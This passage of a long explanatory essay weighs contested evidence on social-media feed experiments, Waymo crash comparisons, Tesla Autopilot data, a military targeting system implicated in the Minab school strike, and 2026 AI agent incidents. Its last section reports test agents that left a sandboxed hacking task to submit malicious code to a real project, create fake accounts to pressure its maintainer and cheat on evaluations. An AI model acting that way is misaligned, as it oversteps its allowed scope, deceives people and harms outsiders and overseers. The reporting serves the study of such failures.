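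People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts, and on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not change measurably. Two companion studies on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Each of these trials had more than 20,000 people, so they could have detected much smaller effects than the police trials in Philadelphia could.

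People still read the experiments in opposite ways. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the platforms' main features don't cause harmful polarization by themselves. *Science*, which published three of the first four papers, put them on a cover with the words "Wired to Split". The experiments can't settle that larger question, because they changed individuals' feeds for three months while everyone around them, including politicians and news sites, kept adapting to the usual algorithm. If the algorithm had polarized the country over a decade, changing one person's feed for an autumn might not reverse the effect.

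In 2024 Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Around election day, in the middle of the experiment, Facebook made emergency changes to its usual algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources then fell by about a quarter, so for part of the experiment the control group's feed contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

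Suppose 4% of the news in an ordinary feed comes from untrustworthy sources, the emergency changes reduce this to 3%, and the chronological feed has 5%. The chronological feed would look two percentage points worse than the emergency feed, but only one point worse than the ordinary feed. If the ordinary feed's share were above 5%, the chronological feed would look better than the ordinary one. A reader who took the study to show that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation may have been crediting the algorithm with the effect of a temporary measure.

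Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, replying that their article had already cautioned that the results might have been different at another time or with another ranking system. The random assignment was still sound, so their estimates are valid for the feeds people had that autumn. Bagchi and colleagues are right to object to applying those estimates to other months. Their objection mainly affects the findings on how much misinformation people saw. It is harder to say whether the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's politics, because Facebook had switched it off during the most heated weeks after the campaign.

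## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

People who argue about whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers often have different kinds of driver in mind. Some picture the average motorist, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, while others picture a careful driver who slows down near a school. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has been compared with both, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts on the same crash.

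### A crash near a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but makes no rules, gave a preliminary account in March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the street between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, which was traveling at 17 mph, braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

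Waymo had already written in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. The company added that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

### The driver who never looks away

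Waymo's post attributes the 14 mph to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming it. The description matches a simulated driver that the company calls NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard when it appears. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* acknowledges that such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population". The model is therefore a stricter standard than the average motorist.

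The model's reaction time starts when something violates the driver's expectations, and it is shorter if the surprise develops quickly. Waymo fitted these reaction times to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses the model to test new software. The simulated driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo keeps the best result, whereas a real person would have to choose one manoeuvre. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

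However, the comparison begins only once there is a hazard to react to. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the right comparison is with a "careful and competent" driver, who adjusts to risks that are already apparent. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, quotes federal investigators' description of the scene, which included other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A careful driver would have expected a child to run out and slowed down beforehand. Koopman also says in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

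Waymo's own research supports him on this. In the Chandler simulations, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent maneuver, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. Waymo counts that caution as a safety benefit when its cars show it. But a comparison that starts both drivers at 17 mph can't show that both were going too fast.

### Seventeen or twelve miles an hour

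The distance a car needs to stop has two parts:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the rate at which the car then slows. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking. Waymo's post doesn't give t, a, or the girl's distance from the car when she appeared. A human driver might take 1 second to react and then slow the car by 7 meters per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the car would travel 7.6 m before the brakes take hold and another 4.1 m before it stops, or 11.7 m in all.

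Under these assumptions, Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies that the girl was about 8.9 m ahead, because the human would cover 7.6 m before braking and another 1.3 m while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. Koopman doesn't name a speed for his careful driver, but at 12 mph that driver would stop within 7.4 m, before reaching her.

| Driver | Starting speed | Delay | Distance needed to stop | Result if the girl is 8.9 m ahead |
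|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human at the speed limit | 25 mph | 1 s | 20.1 m | Hits her at 25 mph |
| Waymo's attentive human | 17 mph | 1 s | 11.7 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Careful human | 12 mph | 1 s | 7.4 m | Stops 1.5 m short |
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 0.7 s | 9.4 m | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Waymo's car, driven more slowly | 12 mph | 0.7 s | 5.8 m | Stops 3.1 m short |

The 0.7 seconds for Waymo's car is the delay that would let it slow to 6 mph in the same 8.9 m. Its only advantage over the attentive human is then a delay 0.3 seconds shorter. That difference matters a good deal at 17 mph, but at 12 mph neither the car nor the human driver would hit her.

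This result doesn't depend much on the assumed delay. If the delay was longer, the girl must have been further away for Waymo's 14 mph figure to be right, which also gives the slower driver more room. With the same braking, the driver at 12 mph stops in time for any delay longer than about a third of a second. The assumption that she would still have appeared 8.9 m ahead is weaker. A slower car would have been somewhere else on the street when she ran out, so the formula can't show what would have happened to her that morning.

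Waymo looks much better when compared with a less careful human driver. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an academic named Riggs said that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many people driving in a school zone. The limit where the girl was hit was 25 mph, and a human driving at that speed would have reached her before starting to brake.

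### Is the careful driver a fair standard?

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by an advocate of driving automation, sides with Koopman on this crash after considering several objections to his standard. One objection is that a critic can say in hindsight after any crash that the car should have been going more slowly, and if that is enough to condemn it, no driverless car could ever be cleared. The essay accepts this danger in general, but argues that an investigator doesn't need hindsight to call for caution in this case, because the crossing guard, the children and the double-parked cars were visible before the girl ran out.

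The essay's author is most troubled by the objection that delay would do harm. If regulators hold back cars that drive better than the average person until they match a careful professional, tired and drunk people will drive some of the miles those cars would have driven. The author replies that a car meeting the higher standard would also replace drunk drivers, and that few people would accept a system that drives better than average but is careless around children.

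The essay proposes setting firm rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during school hours. Santa Monica already had such a rule, but its 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. On the assumptions above, a human obeying that limit would still have hit the girl, though at about 8 mph.

### Cleared before the findings

The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed or cause. But Newton's local news article, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, reported that the agency had concluded the car "did not behave recklessly" and had found that heavy braking greatly reduced its speed. The NTSB had written only that the car braked, and the claim that its speed fell greatly came from Waymo.

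Newton also wrote that the car had probably broken the 15 mph limit moments earlier, which the NTSB had not said either, so sympathy for Waymo does not fully explain the mistake. Not all the local coverage made it. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* and the Santa Monica Lookout both reported that the investigation was still open.

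In September 2026 the NTSB's page on the crash still had only the preliminary account, and no final report has turned up since. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened its own investigation in January. It is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, which is closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's. Video would help outsiders judge. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school camera, and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video.

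### Counting crashes over 50 million miles

One crash reveals almost nothing about how often a company's cars crash. To compare them with human drivers, a reviewer needs the number of crashes and miles driven for both. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps, while police records of human drivers' crashes include only those that people report. Federal estimates suggest that about half of all crashes, and about a third of those that injure someone, are not reported to police.

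In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, addressed this mismatch in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those where a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. That left 736 with a usable description.

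The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles this way, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't then use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

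The result depends heavily on the researchers' reading, as their own figures make clear:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the researchers read | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row unfairly compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. But someone who downloaded the federal data could make this comparison and conclude in good faith that Waymos crash more than people do. For Waymo only to match human drivers, the researchers must have been wrong to reject about 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected, which seems unlikely.

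Police involvement also provides a rough check on the researchers' judgment. Reports mention it for 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those they rejected. If these shares, which cover all the companies, also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes. Waymo's rate would then be about 59% lower than that of human drivers, which is close to the published result.

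### What the average hides

The 68% is an average over different places and kinds of crash. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there. Its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than humans did. Their rate of crashes involving cyclists was slightly higher than that of humans, but there were only three such crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

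Teoh and colleagues found a larger reduction, 81%, for crashes that injured someone. Part of the reduction came from having fewer people to hurt, since almost half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. That part may still count for a city that wants fewer injuries, but it doesn't help a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi.

The study also can't resolve Koopman's objection. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human rate doesn't make a system "safe", because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They consider how well a human *could* drive a legitimate question, but police records can't settle it because nobody counts the miles driven by careful people.

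Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would expect for human drivers. Supporters can cite this difference of 86 crashes even if Koopman is right about the crash in Santa Monica.

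Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes becomes about 74%. Waymo's comparison of crashes in which an airbag went off needs no such correction, and it also shows an 82% reduction. This comparison is a useful check on the empty-car problem too, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

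The choice of roads matters more than the correction, especially in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo uses only the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Waymo's method is probably closer to measuring how humans would do on the same streets, but it also makes Waymo look better. In the comparison least favorable to Waymo, its own rate in the city, 0.67, is still 47% below the lower human rate of 1.27, although the two figures cover different years.

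The result is similar in a stricter comparison. In a study Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers of recent models, which have better safety features than older cars. The study doesn't isolate careful drivers, but it shows that Waymo's advantage isn't limited to comparisons with people in old cars.

### What required reports settled

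Because companies must report their crashes, supporters and critics now argue mostly about the same list of events. Waymo also publishes the ID number of each crash it counts and its mileage in each area, so an outsider can redo its calculations. No one could do this with the Army's scores for individual Scuds. The IIHS researchers had no stake in Waymo's success, although two of them had helped a group that included Waymo employees write a checklist of good methods.

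Readers still took the study differently. The institute titled its announcement *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), while the car site Jalopnik ran the headline *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026). The sceptical headline had some basis, since the institute itself complained about the data. But a dispute over how well the data support a 68% reduction is narrower than one over whether the cars are safer at all.

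Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but an average human driver would have about a one-in-three chance of the same record. Over 271 million miles, the human rate implies about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had three, its true rate could be half the human rate, but average human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo also says that it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

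Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The NTSB is investigating reports from Austin's school district that Waymos repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. One such incident, in January 2026, involved no crash, so it doesn't count toward a crash rate. Waymo has said it is confident its cars do better around school buses than humans, while Koopman thinks the available data suggest the cars may be ten times worse. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 of the company's vehicles.

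The largest gap in the reporting rules is that no federal rule requires companies to disclose how far their cars drive. Waymo does so voluntarily, and Teoh and colleagues relied on the company's own figure of 50 million miles. They also found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a former rival, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without mileage. They recommend that regulators require companies to report monthly mileage for each location.

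### Tesla's missing miles

An earlier dispute shows how damaging bad mileage data can be. In January 2017 NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver is supposed to keep watch. NHTSA reported that the cars' crash rate fell almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Airbags had gone off 1.3 times per million miles before installation and 0.8 times after. Tesla and its supporters repeated the 40% figure, but outsiders could not check it because NHTSA had not released the data.

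Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the data and published its analysis in February 2019. Tesla had supplied records for 43,781 cars, but the mileage before Autosteer was missing for most of them. NHTSA had treated the missing miles as zero but still counted crashes from those cars, which made the crash rate before Autosteer look too high.

Suppose two groups of cars each drive 10 million miles before installation and have 10 crashes each, a rate of 1 per million miles. Afterwards the rate rises to 1.2. If the analyst loses the second group's early mileage but keeps its crashes, the earlier rate becomes 20 crashes in 10 million miles, or 2 per million. The analyst would then report a 40% drop in the crash rate when it had actually risen by 20%.

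Only 5,714 of the Teslas had complete mileage records. Among these, the firm found that the crash rate *rose* by 59% after installation. The 59% is weak evidence too. It comes from about an eighth of the cars, which may not be typical, and the records show when Tesla installed Autosteer, not whether drivers used it. The analysis did establish that the data could not support the 40%. NHTSA itself had said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was.

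Insurers now make similar judgments about Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving. Axios reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and decided the software justified a 50% cut in its rates. Unlike the regulator in 2017, Lemonade will lose money if it has misread the data.

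## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

Outsiders can check most of Waymo's safety claims because the company publishes its crashes and mileage. The US military, by contrast, has released almost nothing about the missiles that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Its planners relied that day on Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, and people have argued ever since about whether Maven was to blame. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

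### What happened

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as reported by Air Force Times.

NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) said the pictures suggested a precision strike on the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate guided munitions, which makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation. Video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day, and Just Security notes that only the United States is known to operate Tomahawks in this war. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to American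 responsibility. Israel has said it had no role, according to the Washington Post (2026). As of June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

Sources differ on the death toll. Airwars (2026), a nonprofit that tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a total of 156, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old fetus, and withdrew an earlier Iranian figure of 168. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many news reports describe the school as a girls' school.

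### How Maven works and where people decide

Palantir, an American software company, built the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system can also rank targets and recommend weapons, and that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, scans and summarizes documents for Maven.

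Accounts differ on how much Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets.

The Minab base was probably on a target list long before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that analysts choose fixed targets in advance, US Central Command keeps the list, and military lawyers examine it. In the last day or two before a strike, other reviewers check that each target is still legitimate. If something looks odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. The experts Albergotti spoke to didn't know whether anyone had requested one at Minab.

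Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. A human decision doesn't settle the argument about blame, because an officer can approve a target after studying it for an hour or after glancing at a screen that shows no reason for doubt.

### The same findings under different headlines

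In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased review. Investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven all contributed to the strike. They also found that cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm had made matters worse, and that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school.

Other outlets turned this list into different headlines. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blamed Maven, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), published a day earlier, blamed the data. Both articles mention both factors. A French article's headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but its summary of Bloomberg's report lists Maven as one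 of several contributing factors. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The Los Angeles Times had earlier reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The note never reached commanders because the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database. Then in July, three people had told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", repeatedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

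People who say the AI failed, the data failed or the people failed can all find support in these reports. Each claim depends on comparing the strike with a different alternative, and testing each one would require different records.

| Claim | Alternative to compare with | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI failed | The same data without Maven | Maven's log for this target: whether it proposed the base or moved it up the list, what reviewers saw, and how long they looked |
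| The data failed | Maven with current data | The history of the target's entry: the date of every image and review, and who could read the 2019 note |
| The people failed | The same tools with a slower review | The warnings: who dismissed them, on whose orders, and how often staff dropped a target after following one up |

### The same data without Maven

If the base was already on the list, planners without Maven would have seen the same outdated entry and might well have approved it. Officials took roughly this view in March, when they told The New York Times that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and not the result of new technology. But investigators had not ruled AI out.

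The speed of the strikes is a stronger argument against Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target.

Speed may also have mattered apart from its effect on review. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) cites US officials who said the airstrikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. School staff started contacting parents at around 10. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10:45, while a teacher who survived put the first missile at about 11:16. Many parents had not yet arrived. If the planners had worked without Maven and the US had not struck the base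 until that evening, the strike might have destroyed the same building with almost nobody inside.

A reviewer who counts wrongly chosen targets could therefore clear Maven, while one who counts deaths could not. But planners may have wanted to hit the base in the opening hours with or without Maven, in which case its speed did not contribute to the children's deaths. Reviewers might be able to tell from Maven's log whether the software affected the timing of the strike.

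The Pentagon could also run an experiment in which it gives analysts a batch of target files, a few of them secretly out of date, and has half the analysts use Maven and half work without it. The Minab file is too well known to use, but a list compiled over decades must contain other outdated files.

Maven's involvement alone proves very little about whether it contributed to the strike on the school. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) concludes that it "directly contributed". Like the entry that found a "causal link" in the Meta study, this one is AI-generated and comes from the OECD's incident register. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven was therefore very probably involved at Minab, but it was also involved in the strikes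 that hit what planners meant to hit.

### Maven with current data

The claim that the data failed is the easiest to accept, because an accurate entry would almost certainly have saved the school. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes material about the school that anyone could have looked up.

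However, old pictures can't be the whole explanation. The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, so it dated from about 2019. The wall between the school and the base had gone up by 2016. If both dates are right, the pictures probably showed the wall. Reviewers needed either to see the 2019 note or to have someone compare the pictures with earlier ones, as the analyst who wrote the note apparently did.

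Blaming the data also suits Palantir. The preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Palantir was already in a contract dispute with that agency. Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026) reports that the agency has spent eight years building its own replacement for a Cold War-era intelligence system. Palantir says the results are unreliable and the agency should have considered a commercial product. Palantir's interest in the explanation doesn't make it wrong, and the officials who blamed old data in March were not speaking for the company.

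Bad data would not completely rule out a fault in Maven either. Planners use it to combine many sources, and in this case the source that mattered was missing. The fault could lie in the software or with the agencies that left their databases unconnected, depending on who was responsible for connecting them, which a contract might show.

### The same tools with more time

CNN's report is the best evidence that people failed. If the platform warned officials that the intelligence was old and they carried on, the software performed better than its users. This seems to conflict with the finding that the Pentagon used Maven too much, but both could be true if reviewers trusted the list of targets and treated the warnings as a formality. It is unclear whether the warnings came from Maven or from another part of the platform.

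Whether it was reckless to ignore the warnings depends partly on how common they were. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning, and three of those 600 were actually schools or clinics. A reviewer who followed up every warning would find a serious mistake once in 200 checks, and might come to regard the warnings much as the nurse in the sepsis example regarded hers after forty false alarms. But if each check took two hours, 30 analysts could finish all 600 in a 40-hour week. The United States chose when to start the war, and much of its target list was years old, so it could probably have accepted a week's delay.

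More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check other sources. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times over the years and nobody updated the database. Reading the same entry more slowly could still have led to the strike, whereas a quick internet search might have prevented it. The staff cuts may matter because people responsible for preventing civilian harm have more reason to make that search than people responsible for finding targets.

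Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what the military already does. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm.

Albergotti argues nearly the opposite, that *more* AI might have prevented the strike, because software can read far more public information than analysts can. This is plausible, but the system in use that day already included a language model for reading documents. Albergotti also said in March that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong", but six months later Pentagon investigators reportedly listed reliance on Maven among the causes of the strike.

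### What the Pentagon has withheld

Some people have treated the lack of information as evidence that Maven was involved in the school strike. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* (2026), a fiercely critical commentary, argues that nobody will say whether it was, and that the Pentagon would have denied it if it could. Under the odds rule, silence is evidence of Maven's involvement only if the Pentagon would have been more likely to speak up had Maven played no part. But the Pentagon has said very little about any aspect of the strike, so its silence about Maven has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck, yet four months later the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

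The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also delayed a standard intelligence review, according to CNN reporting published in The Jerusalem Post as *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Eight UN experts had already called for an independent investigation that month, and in July members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon still had not released them.

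The military controls the main evidence about its own system, as the Army did after the Gulf War. This time the most useful records may well exist, because software that sends warnings and stores target files can also record who opened them and when. Publishing the history of this entry, with names and sources removed, would show how old the pictures were, whether anyone dismissed a warning, and how long the last reviewer looked at it.

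## Incidents involving AI agents in 2026

The Pentagon has not released most of its records of the Minab strike. By contrast, AI agents leave a log of almost everything they do, and in 2026 several organisations published findings from their agents' logs. People therefore mostly agree about what happened in these incidents but disagree about why. Some think the agent had a tendency to use harmful methods that would show up in other situations too. Others think it was mistaken about its situation or permissions, or that the people running it had set up a faulty test. The first explanation calls for retraining the model, the second for clearer instructions, and the third for a better test.

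### A hacking test that reached a real programmer

The best-documented incident happened in a test rather than in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could hack by asking agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full hacking ability.

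On July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. An agent running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had turned from the simulated network to a real open-source software project. It had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

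The institute had run its challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs (8%). Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The rate therefore depends on which models are included. Most of the 19 separate actions the institute counted came from one long effort by a single agent.

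The institute says these models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its general-release model, Fable 5. The test was therefore more realistic for those customers than the institute's statement suggests.

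### Who attacked the maintainer?

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, attributed the attacks to the testers, writing on August 5 that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies" by running models with the filters off. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* attributed them to the agents. It appeared in *Scientific American* two days after Willison's post, under the headline "AI agents went 'rogue' again", and described "a growing problem of control". Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* was closer to Willison's view, commenting that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but that people can easily set them up to attack.

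Both sides can find support in the institute's report. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. But the agents had not been told to deceive anyone, and in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Cyber Daily wrote that the models were pushed to transgress because the tasks had no apparent solution, an explanation that fits only some of the runs.

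The institute wrote that it had not previously been clear that a model with alignment training, which is meant to make it reliably act as its makers intend and respect the limits they set, needed such instructions. Yet UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a post from July 21, four days before the first of these actions, reporting that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. The cheating was a warning that the models wouldn't keep to the intended methods, though cheating on a test is very different from attacking a stranger.

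### Two reviews, both by interested parties

On October 23, UK AISI published its review, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports UK AISI's review.

The institute had run the test and held the transcripts. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side could read them in full, while a larger group would see versions without the sensitive details. The two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. The institute could also read each model's chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works. It did not have detailed information about how Anthropic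 trained Mythos 5, which limits what it could say about causes.

Anthropic and the institute both made admissions they had reason to avoid, since a bad disposition in the model would embarrass Anthropic and a badly designed test would embarrass the institute. The institute accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior and paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Under the odds rule, admissions like these should change a reader's view more than a defense would.

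In late July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. Forkast reports that Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That was a reasonable first guess, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a configuration error had made this false. When the UK incident became public a few days later, Anthropic told Axios that it showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such agents (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). But by the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both security controls and the model's behavior, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

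Preparing for outside scrutiny also improved Anthropic's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group that Anthropic had engaged to investigate. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR is also due to review the UK transcripts.

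### Running the incident again

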